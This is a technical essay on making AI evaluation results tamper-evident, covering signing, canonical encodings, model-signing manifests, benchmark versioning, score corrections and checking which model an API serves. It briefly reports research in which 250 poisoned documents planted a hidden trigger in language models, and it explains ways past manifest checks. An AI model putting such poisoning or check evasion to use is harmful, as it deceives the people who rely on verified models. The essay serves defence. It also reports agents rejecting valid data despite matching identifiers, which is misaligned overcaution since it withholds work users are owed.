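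AIREP's history shows why a specification needs this much detail. When Emek Can Doğru independently wrote software for version 0.1.2, it became clear that there were several plausible readings of which bytes to sign, and the existing verifiers accepted only one. For version 0.2, Joel Hillier wrote an independent verifier that reproduced six test calculations byte for byte and matched the expected result in 17 of 18 cases. Abak attributes the remaining disagreement to a mistake in the expected result. Nobody outside the project has yet tested an independent writer and an independent verifier of the same version together.

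### Deterministic CBOR

CBOR, short for Concise Binary Object Representation, stores the same kinds of data as JSON in a compact binary form. It handles some of the awkward cases better than JSON because it can store 9007199254740993 exactly, has an encoding for NaN, and can hold digests and signatures as plain bytes, which JSON has to turn into text.

But CBOR also allows several encodings of one value. Lundblade (2026), in *CBOR Serialization and Determinism*, shows that the list [1, 2] can be encoded as 82 01 02, with its length at the start, or as 9f 01 02 ff, with a marker at the end. The CBOR standard, RFC 8949, therefore includes rules for *deterministic* encoding. Under these rules, a program must use the shortest form that preserves each value, state every length at the start, and sort fields by the bytes of their encoded names.

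Bormann's draft turns these rules into a profile for general use. The profile keeps whole numbers and floating-point numbers distinct, so 124 and 124.0 have different digests, whereas JCS writes both as 124. A lab whose software sometimes stores counts as floating-point numbers would therefore get false alarms with CBOR but not with JCS. Neither scheme normalises Unicode.

Two programs can both use "deterministic CBOR" and still produce different bytes for the same record. A NaN can carry extra bits of information, which Bormann's draft preserves. Lundblade's draft permits only one NaN, with the bytes f9 7e 00, and requires programs to reject any other or convert it to that one. Mahy notes that CBOR's earlier specification used a different sorting rule, which put shorter encoded names first. The two orders agree when all names are text but can differ when some are numbers. For example, the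 older rule puts −1, which takes one byte, before 100, which takes two, and the current rule reverses them.

A record should therefore name the exact rules and version its digest depends on. Neither draft is a standard. Bormann's expired in April 2026, and Lundblade's was still in progress in July.

### Signing the stored bytes

The Dead Simple Signing Envelope, or DSSE, avoids canonicalization by signing whatever bytes the program has stored. *DSSE Protocol* (2024) puts a version label in front, followed by the length and name of the data type and the length of the data. For a one-field result, with a type name made up for the purpose, the signer signs:

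```
DSSEv1 31 application/vnd.lab.result+json 14 {"score":0.62}
```

The type name is 31 bytes long and the data is 14. The lengths show where each one ends, so two different pairs of type name and data can't be joined into the same bytes. A specific type name also keeps data meant for one use from being mistaken for data meant for another. The protocol advises against a general label such as "JSON", because two applications could read the same JSON differently.

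To verify a record, a program checks the signature, rejects types it doesn't support, and only then parses the data. It must parse exactly the bytes it checked. If it extracts the data from the envelope a second time with a different parser, the repeated-field trick may work again.

In-toto, a framework for recording the steps of building software, formerly canonicalized its records before signing them. Krishna's *in-toto* gives security as the reason for replacing that method with the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). Model-signing tools also put their manifests in DSSE envelopes.

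Even when a format is simple, the code that builds the bytes can have errors. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53015 · Npm · @Sigstore/Core* (2026) describes a flaw in a JavaScript library for Sigstore, a signing service. When the library prepared the type name for signing, it kept only the last byte of each character's code point. The letter š has code point 0161 and a has 0061, so both became 61, and an attacker could replace one with the other in the type name without invalidating the signature. As in Amazon's case, the signing and hashing worked correctly. According to Mondoo's *CVE 2026 48758*, version 3.2.1 fixed the flaw.

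### Whether to canonicalize at all

Latacora's guide calls canonicalization a quagmire that attracts vulnerabilities, and recommends signing the exact bytes instead. The guide is about requests that one program sends and another checks within seconds. Later versions of Amazon's system moved toward this approach, and the current one signs the raw body of the request. Equivalent requests with different bytes then have different signatures, but this seldom matters in practice.

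Rundgren and colleagues argue instead for signing records in canonical form, which keeps them as ordinary JSON that people can read and tools can search. DSSE's usual envelope stores the data in base64, a text encoding that people must decode before reading. A lab could keep a readable copy next to the signed bytes, but this would roughly double the size of the record, and every verifier would have to check that the two copies agree.

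According to Lundblade, deterministic encoding is necessary where the parties independently construct the data to be hashed, and otherwise they can pass on the exact bytes. A harness that writes a results file once and never edits it needs no canonical form. But a verifier who marks the 200 answers again and builds a new results record needs one to compare the digests. So does a lab that keeps its records in a database that doesn't preserve the original text. PostgreSQL's `jsonb` format, for example, discards spaces, reorders fields and keeps only the last of any fields with the same name.

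A lab can also publish both digests, one of the stored bytes and one of the canonical form. If only the first has changed, the file was probably reformatted, which an investigator can confirm by looking at it.

In *Same Data, Different Bytes*, Gao and Clark (2026) tested how much such a pair of digests helps AI agents decide whether to trust a file. They started from DataFacts, a scheme in which a data owner publishes a description of a dataset and a checksum. The checksum ignores spaces and field order but treats 34 and 34.0 as different. Gao and Clark added an identifier, computed by normalising Unicode, applying JCS and hashing the result with SHA-256. To avoid the problem of large numbers, their program reads each number as an exact decimal, converts it, and checks that the output has the same value. If it doesn't, the program reports the file as unsupported. It would do this for the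 RFC's sample, because JCS rounds 333333333.33333329.

The experiment used 36 pieces of JSON data and six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. It tested the agents on each piece under three conditions, in which the data was equivalent but written differently, the data was altered, or the owner's record was unreachable. The agents had only general-purpose tools, those tools plus a checksum verifier, or those tools plus both the verifier and the new identifier. With three repeats, there were 648 trials for each combination of condition and tool set. To count as correct, an agent had to accept equivalent data and answer a question from it, reject altered data because it found a mismatch, or try to reach the unreachable record and then report that it couldn't verify the data.

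| Correct outcomes | General tools | With checksum | With new identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent data accepted | 18.4% | 28.5% | 98.8% |
| Altered data rejected | 65.9% | 93.8% | 97.4% |
| Missing reference reported | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The new identifier improves on the checksum almost entirely by avoiding false alarms, as expected, since a checksum already gives an agent good grounds to reject altered data. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the equivalent files with the general tools or the checksum, but 94.4% of them with the new identifier. The remaining errors came from the agents, some of which rejected data or withheld judgment even though the identifier matched.

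The figures don't show how often such problems occur in practice. Gao and Clark chose the rewritten versions themselves and designed their rules to handle those kinds of rewriting. They ran the test in a small, controlled network and assumed that the owner's published identifier was genuine. They also treated 21.5 and 21.500 as equal, which they advise against where the number of decimal places conveys a measurement's precision. A lab that writes 0.620 to claim a third reliable digit would need different rules.

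## Manifests that cover many files at once

To check the score of 124 out of 200, the customer needs the questions, the transcripts and the model as well as the results file, and the model alone often consists of dozens of files. The lab could publish a digest for each file. It can also write a *manifest*, a list of all the files with their digests, and hash that list to get a single digest that fixes the contents of every file.

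### A manifest for the running example

Suppose the lab keeps the evaluation in a folder of six files. The manifest gives each file's path, meaning its name and location within the folder, followed by its digest:

```
questions.jsonl       h6
scores.json           h5
settings.json         h7
tokenizer.json        h8
transcripts.jsonl     h9
weights.safetensors   h10
```

The tokenizer file contains the rules for splitting text into tokens. The lab wrote `scores.json` in canonical form, so its digest is still h5. The customer writes down h11, the digest of the whole list.

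If the employee changes 124 to 142, `scores.json` no longer matches h5. If they also replace h5 in the manifest, the manifest no longer matches h11. A customer who wants to check only the score needs the manifest and `scores.json` but not the weights. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives a similar reason for hashing files individually. Model hubs, the websites that distribute models, often offer one model in several file formats, and a user needs to check only the format they will load.

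Computers don't all list a folder's files in the same order, so the manifest needs a fixed order, here alphabetical. It also needs each file's path. If a manifest listed only sorted digests, someone could swap the names of two files, say `scores-early.json` and `scores-final.json`, without changing the list, and the final model would appear to have the early model's score. Many systems allow line breaks in file names, so the format must also prevent one entry from looking like two.

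A signed manifest protects more than separate signatures on each file because it covers one particular combination of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that when files are signed separately, users can mix signed files that were never meant to go together. Someone could put the settings from one run next to the scores from another, and every signature would be valid. But even with a signed manifest, the lab could have included weights that never produced the transcripts in the folder, and the signature would still be valid.

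Stokes, England and Kane (2021) proposed signed manifests for machine learning datasets, software and models in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They adapted a system for authenticating images and video. A manifest could link to other manifests, so the manifest for a model trained further on new data could identify both the original model and the datasets. They observed that training data rarely came with more than an MD5 hash on a website.

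### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has since developed a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, announced it in June 2025, nearly three months after the first stable version of the software. An OMS signature is a separate file with several layers:

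```
model.sig
  Sigstore bundle          what a verifier needs to check the signature
    DSSE envelope          the signature
      in-toto statement    the content that the lab signed
        manifest           each path with its digest
```

An in-toto statement has a *subject*, which identifies one or more files by their digests, and a *predicate*, which makes a claim about them. Sigstore's documentation is inconsistent about which part holds the manifest, the list of file paths and their digests. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes the list as the subject, but Sigstore's library documentation, *model_signing*, describes a predicate that identifies all the components. The project changed the format shortly before version 1.0, so the first description may be out of date. Anyone writing an independent verifier should examine a real signature file.

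A predicate can also contain an evaluation result. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests signed claims of the form "model X has property P", where the property can be a score on a particular test. The signature shows who made the claim, so readers can stop trusting that signer if the claim turns out to be false. This works well for claims outsiders can test, but not for a score on secret questions, which they may never be able to disprove.

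The DSSE envelope holds the statement and its signature. The bundle adds the public key, a certificate, or proof of an entry in a public log of signatures, depending on how the lab signed. The software writes all this to `model.sig` by default and leaves the model's files unchanged. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers a separate file because putting the signature inside the model would mean adapting a growing number of model formats.

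To sign a model, the software hashes the files in the model's folder, builds the manifest and statement, and signs the result. It normally uses SHA-256 on whole files, but it can hash large files in one-gigabyte pieces to save time. To verify a model, it first checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the signed manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting `config.json` from a signed copy of IBM's Granite model made verification fail.

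Verification software can have bugs too. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 fixed an error in the command-line tool. After a failed verification, the tool also printed that verification had passed and returned the exit code for success. An automated system that relied on this code would have accepted an altered model. A lab can catch such bugs by regularly testing its verifier on a deliberately altered file.

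### Which hubs sign models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so the signature does not reveal changes made between training and signing. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication.

The catalog also includes models that NVIDIA didn't train, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses as its example. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, but users need a digest or signature from Meta to check whether they match Meta's release. Users following the instructions also download NVIDIA's certificate from the catalog's own service, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the certificate along with the model and signature.

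OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experimental prototype that integrated OMS into Google's hub, Kaggle. In the prototype, the hub automatically signs each upload in the uploader's name. This is convenient, but it weakens one of the main arguments for model signing. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but that is true only if the publisher signs the model before the hub receives it. A hub that signs for its users could alter a model before signing it.

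Hugging Face, the largest hub for open models, does not appear to have built OMS into its service as of late 2026. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* mentioned Hugging Face only as a possible place to integrate the software. Publishers can sign models without a hub. IBM does this with Granite, but describes the feature as experimental.

### What a manifest can miss

A manifest protects only the files it lists. The OMS software leaves out files that belong to Git by default, and the signer can exclude others. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, this option is meant for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the signer won't distribute. But the software can't check whether a file matters. A lab could exclude the transcripts because they are large, and someone could then change 18 marks in them without affecting the signature. Since version 1.1.0, the signature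 has recorded which files the signer excluded, and the verifier's software can skip them automatically. The verifier should read the list of exclusions before relying on a successful check.

Files added after signing cause a different problem. Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, normally loads weights in the safetensors format if it finds them, even if the folder also contains weights in an older format. An attacker who can't alter signed weights in the older format could add a safetensors file next to them. OMS verification normally fails if there are extra files, but version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore them. With this option, verification can pass, but the program may load the attacker's weights. A safer program would load only files listed in the manifest. Hubs could also reject uploads that contain unlisted files, as the Coalition for Secure AI suggests.

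Some additions are legitimate, as an evaluator may want to add a signed test result to a model that its developer signed months earlier. In December 2025, Bean (2025) proposed excluding signature and attestation files by default, so that evaluators can add such results without invalidating the original signature.

A *symbolic link* is an entry in a folder that points to a file stored elsewhere. Download tools often use links to avoid storing the same file twice. OMS software stops with an error if it finds a link, unless the user allows them, as NVIDIA's recommended command does. Someone without access to the model's folder may be able to change a linked file after verification. Ordinary files can also change after verification, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a model immediately before loading it.

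Some models also download code when they run. With the user's permission, the Transformers library can load a model whose configuration refers to Python code in another online repository. The manifest covers the configuration but not the code, so the code's owner can change how the model behaves while every listed file still matches. To prevent this, the lab can copy the code into the folder and list it, or specify the exact version to download.

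Some large datasets have the same weakness because they contain links instead of content. LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that, for $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains from the list to control 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000. Anyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards would have received the attacker's images, although the list and its digest had not changed.

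Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of the affected datasets and recommended publishing a digest of each item along with its link. The download tool img2dataset can now check such digests. Even a few altered items may matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

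Digests for individual items also produce false alarms, because websites often resize or recompress images, and they can't recover an image that has disappeared. Two labs that start from the same list may therefore train on different data, even if both reject every mismatch, so each lab needs a second manifest of the items it obtained. For a test of 200 questions, keeping a copy of every linked image as well usually takes little storage, and the lab can show the copies to an auditor even if copyright prevents it from publishing them.

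### Linking a printed number to its evidence

A manifest can list both a results file and the report based on it, but it doesn't show that they agree. If an author types 0.71 in the report when the results file contains 0.62, both files still match their digests.

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, address this by linking each printed number to the evidence behind it. They measured computer hardware rather than AI models, but a lab could organise an evaluation the same way. They hash each *observation*, meaning the record of one measurement. A *reduction* names a calculation, such as taking a median, and contains the digests of its inputs and the result. A *claim* contains the number as printed, its unit and the digest of its evidence. A *root* lists the digests of all the claims. Together, these records form an *evidence graph*.

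In the running example, each of the 200 marked answers would be an observation. One reduction would divide the number of correct answers by 200, and a claim would give the printed score of 0.62. If someone changed a mark, the digest of that observation would change, and so would every digest that depends on it, up to the root. As with h1, readers need to get the original root from somewhere a forger can't change.

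The paper reports that an NVIDIA graphics card performs 242.4 trillion operations a second on a type of matrix multiplication. To check this number, a reader finds the claim and follows the digests back to the calculation that produced the median, and then to the 24 repeated measurements. The reader hashes each of these records, recalculates the median and compares it with the printed number. The checking program can do this for the whole archive without a network connection or a graphics card.

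The archive contains 240 observations, from ten workloads with 24 repeats each, and the paper makes 70 claims. Alpay and Başaran also put the claims in a Merkle tree, so a reader can confirm with seven digests that a particular number is one of the 70. This check shows only that the authors committed to the number. The reader still has to repeat the calculation to find out whether the number follows from the measurements.

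Alpay and Başaran also tested whether the hardware's results were correct. A verifier can check a matrix multiplication by multiplying both sides of the equation by random numbers, which takes much less work than repeating the whole multiplication. Normal rounding caused a discrepancy of about 0.0003. Flipping a single bit in the result raised it to 0.002, above their limit of 0.0006. But they had published the random numbers so that anyone could repeat the check, and a cheat who knew them could alter the result by half its size without detection. When they derived the random numbers from the result's own digest instead, the check detected the alteration.

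This test checks whether the multiplication is right, but not how long it took. A dishonest author could invent 24 timings with a median of 242.4 before hashing anything, and the archive would still pass its audit. A verifier has no comparable equation for checking a language model's answers. An evidence graph for the lab's evaluation would therefore show how the lab got from 200 stored marks to 0.62, but not whether the model gave the answers that the lab marked.

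## Tying a score to the exact test that produced it

A score also depends on how the lab ran the test. LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta, has been reported as scoring both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different evaluation harnesses, the software used to run the test. A record that gave only the model, test and score would pass an integrity check for either result, but readers wouldn't know which other scores they could fairly compare that result with.

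*Version binding* ties a result to the exact model, data, code and settings that produced it. Evaluators often can't hash a model they access through a provider's service, but they usually have most other parts of the test and can record exactly what they used.

### What a score depends on

Each part of a test has an identifier that fixes it, and a looser label that people often write down instead:

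| Part of the test | Identifier that fixes it | Weaker label |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and their split | Digest of the items used, in order, with their reference answers | Dataset name, "test split" |
| Prompt template | Digest of the template and of each finished prompt | "Standard prompt" |
| Harness | Git commit, plus a digest of the list of installed packages | Name and version number |
| Tools and container | Digest of the container image | Tag such as "latest" |
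| Sampling settings and seed | Every value, hashed in canonical form | "Default settings" |
| Time limits and retries | Every value, in the same settings file | Often nothing |
| Scorer | Commit or digest of the scoring code, with its settings | Metric name, such as "accuracy" |
| Judge model, if one marks the answers | Digest of its weights or a dated snapshot, plus a digest of its instructions | Model name |

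A split is one part of a dataset, usually for training or testing. A container packages a program with the system files it needs, so that it runs the same way on different machines. The image digest fixes those files, whereas the publisher can later point the name "latest" at a different image. A version number is better, but it is reliable only if the publisher never changes the code without changing the number. A Git commit identifies the code that ran only if there were no uncommitted changes at the time of the test.

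A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices. Reusing it should make those choices repeatable, but Batzner and colleagues found a case where the test questions differed even though the seed, input files and item numbers matched. They were rerunning tests from HELM, Stanford's evaluation harness. In one test, a model must decide whether two product listings describe the same product. HELM builds a table of possible pairs, uses a fixed seed to draw 1,000 of them, and numbers them. A newer release of pandas, the library HELM uses to build the table, put the rows in a different order, so HELM drew different pairs with the same seed.

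All 1,000 item numbers in the rerun matched the official record, but none of the item digests did. Anyone who joined the two sets of results by number would have compared answers to different questions. A lab should therefore hash the items as sent, after the harness has drawn, shuffled and formatted them.

A different problem arises when a model chooses its words partly at random, because its answers can change between runs. Batzner and colleagues also reran a test of factual knowledge that uses this kind of sampling, and about 92% of the individual scores matched the official record. If a model gets an item right with probability p, two independent runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 when p is 0.9. A verifier who reruns such a test should therefore expect some scores to differ even if nobody edited the record. To check the recorded score, the verifier needs the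 model's original answers.

### Changing only the harness

Xiao (2026), in *ClawProBench*, measured how far an agent's score moves when the model and the tasks stay the same. Xiao used 68 office-style tasks, each of which gives the agent a set of files and asks for an answer in a fixed JSON format. Programs then check the result without a judge model. The score for one attempt is

S = G × (0.65C + 0.35P) × (1 − E)

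where C is the share of correctness points the agent earned, P measures how well it worked (for example, whether it read the evidence it needed), E is a penalty for unnecessary tool calls, and G lowers the score for safety violations. Each agent attempts every task three times. A *strict pass* means that it passed all three.

For agents, the harness includes a runtime, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. Xiao first ran four models under four releases of one runtime, OpenClaw, dating from March to June 2026, for a total of 3,264 attempts across 16 combinations. Xiao then compared the June release with two other runtimes, IronClaw and NanoClaw, using the same models, tasks and family of checkers.

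| Model | Score, four releases | Strict passes, four releases | Score, three runtimes | Strict passes, three runtimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.6530–0.6806 | 22–29 | 0.6617–0.7029 | 28 in each |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 0.6406–0.6597 | 22–24 | 0.6089–0.6765 | 20–23 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.6426–0.6696 | 27–28 | 0.6020–0.6736 | 18–30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.6139–0.6659 | 15–25 | 0.5957–0.6415 | 11–24 |

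DeepSeek's results changed the most between releases, with its score moving by 0.052 and its number of strict passes by ten. The largest gap between two models under the same release was 0.041, so an update to the runtime could affect a score more than the choice of model. Switching runtimes moved Qwen's score by 0.072, and DeepSeek gained or lost as many as 13 strict passes. Qwen ranked second of the four models under IronClaw and last under NanoClaw.

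Kimi scored 0.66 under OpenClaw and 0.70 under NanoClaw. If the lab's sales team had promised a customer at least 0.70, as in the running example, the lab could have reached the target without editing anything, by switching runtimes and leaving the runtime out of the record.

The ranges probably overstate the effect of the runtime itself. Each score comes from only three attempts per task. Over 37 sets of results, agents solved 66% of these tasks at least once in three attempts but only 29% all three times, so some of the variation is probably chance. Xiao also favoured tasks on which models disagreed, so scores on ordinary tests may be more stable. The runtimes differ in their instructions, tools and safety layers, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. But nobody could investigate a difference at all unless the record included the runtime's version.

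Xiao requires every result to list the runtime's version or digest, the adapter that connects the runtime to the test, digests of the benchmark and checkers, and the rules for time limits and retries. Each result must also record whether the run succeeded, because a clean run and one with unresolved failures measure different things.

### Changing only the scorer

Changing the scorer can move a result even further, and chance plays no part because the answers stay the same. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label 100 sentences as positive or negative. Their first scorer compared the whole answer with the expected label, so a model that gave the right label within a longer sentence got no credit. They then added a step that extracts the label before the comparison, without changing the models' answers.

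| Model | Whole answer | Extracted label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The extraction step raised Llama 2's score by 33 points and left Llama 3.1's unchanged. It also moved Qwen into first place, although the remaining differences are not statistically significant with 100 sentences. If a record names the scorer only as "accuracy", a reader can't tell whether the score was computed with the extraction step.

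Even a metric with a formula can be ambiguous. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, and equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total error on the text and N is the text's length. One common script counts tokens, while lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source tool, can count words. Batzner and colleagues give the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on one dataset as 5.47 by the first method and 8.79 by the second, from the same total error. Someone who unknowingly used the first method for the original model and the second for a compressed copy might conclude that compression had made the model much worse.

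### Which recorded fields are digests

Every Eval Ever is a common format for evaluation results and a public collection of them, which according to Batzner and colleagues held more than 200,000 results by early May 2026. It takes in results from papers, leaderboards and the logs of several harnesses. Two of those harnesses are lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All three formats mix digests with ordinary labels:

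| Format | Digests | Labels and plain values |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | File of individual answers; each item with its reference answer (both optional) | Model, dataset, harness and version, metric, settings |
| Inspect | Git commit of the evaluation's code | Task version, dataset name and location, item numbers, package versions, models, scorers |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Each item, finished prompt and reference answer, in the logs of individual answers | Task version, dataset name or path, harness version |

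An Every Eval Ever record has a summary file and, if the source provides individual answers, a second file containing them. The summary can include the second file's digest, so a reader with the original summary could detect a change to any of the 200 marks. The format has no similar check for the summary itself, whose identifier is a random number unrelated to its content, so a lab would have to hash or sign the summary separately.

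Each item's digest covers the prompt joined to the reference answer. As Batzner and colleagues describe the calculation, nothing marks where the prompt ends and the answer begins. Amazon's first signing system had the same flaw. It hardly matters for matching up results, which is the digest's purpose, but a format meant to catch forgers should separate the two parts.

Many of the results in the collection also lack the settings that a digest would protect. The service or platform that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of the rows. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of rows give the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Batzner and colleagues accepted incomplete records because requiring complete ones would have excluded most existing results. A lab that runs its own tests has all this information, so it has no such reason to leave any of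 it out.

Inspect's logs are much fuller. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log records the code's Git commit and has a "dirty" flag that marks uncommitted changes. If the flag is set, the commit alone doesn't identify the code that ran, so the lab should save the changed files too. The log also lists any settings someone changed during the test, so a verifier should check those as well as the starting settings.

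The dataset entry in an Inspect log has a name, a location and a list of item numbers, but no digest. The entry would look the same if someone replaced the file at that location and kept the numbering. Inspect normally stores the text of every question and reference answer elsewhere in the log, so a verifier can hash that text and compare the result with a hash of the published test.

In lm-evaluation-harness, a task's author types its version number into a configuration file. The *Task Configuration Reference* asks authors to raise the number after any breaking change, but *Task Class* shows that the program reads it from the file and doesn't calculate it from the task's content. Someone can therefore rewrite the prompt template and leave the version at 1.0. The digests of individual prompts would expose this if the lab kept its logs of individual answers. A task usually identifies its dataset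 by a name on the Hugging Face hub, and whoever controls that dataset can upload a new version under the same name.

AuditKIT, an evaluation library by Arora and colleagues, computes one SHA-256 fingerprint from the model's identity, data, prompt format, scorers and settings, and uses it to avoid repeating tests. Arora and colleagues point out that two runs with the same fingerprint can still give different results. Comparing two different fingerprints also doesn't show which part changed, so the lab should keep the separate identifiers in a manifest and treat the fingerprint as a shortcut.

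### When a benchmark needs a new version

Digests are too sensitive to show which scores are comparable. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the scoring code's digest but not the scores. A version number can record the benchmark developers' judgment that a change matters, if they have clear rules for when to raise it.

Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *EvEMTBench*, set out such rules for a benchmark in which models detect and locate faults in electricity grids. The authors must issue a new version if they change any of the following:

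- the correct labels, or the list of possible labels
- which samples count towards a task
- which measurements the model receives, or how the software cuts them into time windows
- the metrics
- the division of the data into training, validation and test sets

Adding a grid, a reference model or an optional test doesn't require a new version, as long as the existing tests stay the same. If a change affects only some tests, the others keep their old version number. Version 1.1.0, for example, has new data splits for models that train on many grids. These keep all simulations of one grid layout in the same set, so no model is tested on a layout from its training data. The splits for models trained and tested on a single grid didn't change, so results on them are still labelled 1.0.0 within the 1.1.0 release.

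By the same rules, the lab in the running example would need a new version of its test if it corrected one wrong reference answer, even if the other 199 stayed the same. It could keep the old version if it added 50 questions in a new category and reported them separately. If it added them to the total, the score would be out of 250 and the test would need a new version.

Oelhaf and colleagues record both a version number and hashes of the data splits. Readers can use the version number to see which results are meant to be comparable, and the hashes to detect a split that somebody changed without raising the number.

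### Correcting a score

Suppose the lab discovers that its scorer rejected correct answers that ended in a full stop. This affected three of the 200 answers, so the number of correct answers rises to 127 and the score to 0.635. If the lab changes the old record, it will no longer match the digest the customer noted, and the customer can't tell the correction from tampering.

The lab should leave the old record alone and write a new one that refers to it:

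```
corrects      h5
correct       127
total         200
score         0.635
transcripts   h9
scorer        h12
reason        scorer rejected right answers ending in a full stop
```

Here h5 is the digest of the old result, h9 is the digest of the unchanged transcripts, and h12 is the digest of the repaired scorer. A verifier with the transcripts and both versions of the scorer can reproduce the scores of 124 and 127, then look at the three answers whose marks changed. If the lab had claimed 142 and given the same reason, the verifier would find 15 newly accepted answers that the full stop doesn't explain.

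The lab can rescore a test only if it kept the model's answers. If it has to ask the model again, the result is a new measurement rather than a correction, and the record should label it that way. The lab should apply the repaired scorer to every model it compares. Arora and colleagues' extraction step raised one model's score by 33 points and left another's unchanged, so rescoring only a favoured model could change a ranking even if the repair was justified.

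Old answers are easier to rescore if the rules for accepting them are stored with the data. In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) test how well models read handwritten prescriptions, where one drug ingredient may have several acceptable names. They list those names next to each reference answer instead of in the scoring code, so a later change to the code can't change the list unnoticed. When they replaced their single rate of invented content with counts by severity, they kept the old rate beside the new figures and labelled it superseded.

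Inspect has a function for editing individual scores. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that the function keeps the original value in the score's history, adds the edit to the event log, and recalculates the totals. Each edit has a time, an author and an optional reason. UK AISI calls this a complete audit trail, which is fair if everyone uses the function. But the history is in the same file as the score, and the editor can enter any name as the author. The employee who wants to turn 124 into 142 can change the file directly and leave no record of the change, or add a false one.

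By default, Inspect saves an edited log over the original, which changes the file's digest. A lab that wants tamper-evident corrections should hash the original log, save the edited one under a new name, and put the old digest in Inspect's free-form field for edit details. Running a new scorer over the whole log is safer. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, this creates a separate file ending in "-scored" and keeps the old scores next to the new ones, unless the user chooses to overwrite the file or the scores.

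Batzner and colleagues propose a similar policy for Every Eval Ever, although they have had no disputes to test it on. Faulty records stay in the collection. A correction is a new record that points back to the old one, and a withdrawn record gets a flag and a reason. But the links use the records' random identifiers instead of digests, so a link would still work if someone changed the record it pointed to. The policy also adds a field to the old record that points forward to its replacement. This helps readers, but it changes the old record's bytes, so anyone who had noted its digest would get a false alarm. Keeping the forward links in a separate index would avoid this.

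## Tying a score to the model that is being served

The lab in the running example has the model's weights, so it can hash them and list the digest h10 in its manifest. Most customers never receive the weights. They use the model through an *API*, a connection over which their software sends prompts to the provider's machines and gets text back. The reply usually includes the model's name, but the provider's software fills in that name and could give the same one whichever model produced the text. A customer can hash the reply, but has no weights to hash and compare with h10.

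A customer who reads that a model scored 0.62 and then pays to use it relies on the seller's word that the model being served is the one that was scored. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. They identified 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses at which a service offers a particular model) from three of the services, using a tool that infers from a model's answers which model wrote them, and 11 failed. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% of questions right through Google's own API but about 37% through the shadow APIs.

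Zhang and colleagues caution that a drop in scores doesn't show what caused it, and that even a fingerprint matching another model is evidence of substitution but not proof. Still, a researcher who published 37% as Gemini's score could have misled readers about Gemini despite keeping perfect records of every question, answer and setting.

### Aliases, snapshots and the system around the model

An *alias* is a model name whose target can change, and a *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* stated that aliases move to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. A record that names the model by alias therefore also needs the date to identify the version, and even then there may be a few days when either version could have answered.

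It is hard to tell from a model's name whether it identifies a fixed version or is an alias. Anthropic's snapshot names used to end in a date, but according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, names since the 4.6 generation have no date and still identify a fixed version. A name with a version number can also become an alias later. When DeepSeek retired its V4 Flash model, it temporarily redirected requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to another model. This kept customers' requests from suddenly failing, but a tester who missed the announcement would record the other model's score under the retired model's name.

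Even an accurate snapshot name identifies only the model, which is one part of the system customers use. The provider may put its own instructions, the *system prompt*, in front of the customer's text. Filters may block a question or an answer. Routing software decides which machine, and sometimes which model, handles a request. The provider also chooses the numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each weight. Lower precision is cheaper but can change the answers.

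Each of these can change while the model's name stays the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of the chatbot Grok three times in 2025. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the running example, a new filter that refused ten questions the model used to get right would lower the number of correct answers from 124 to 114, for a score of 0.57, but the weights would still match h10.

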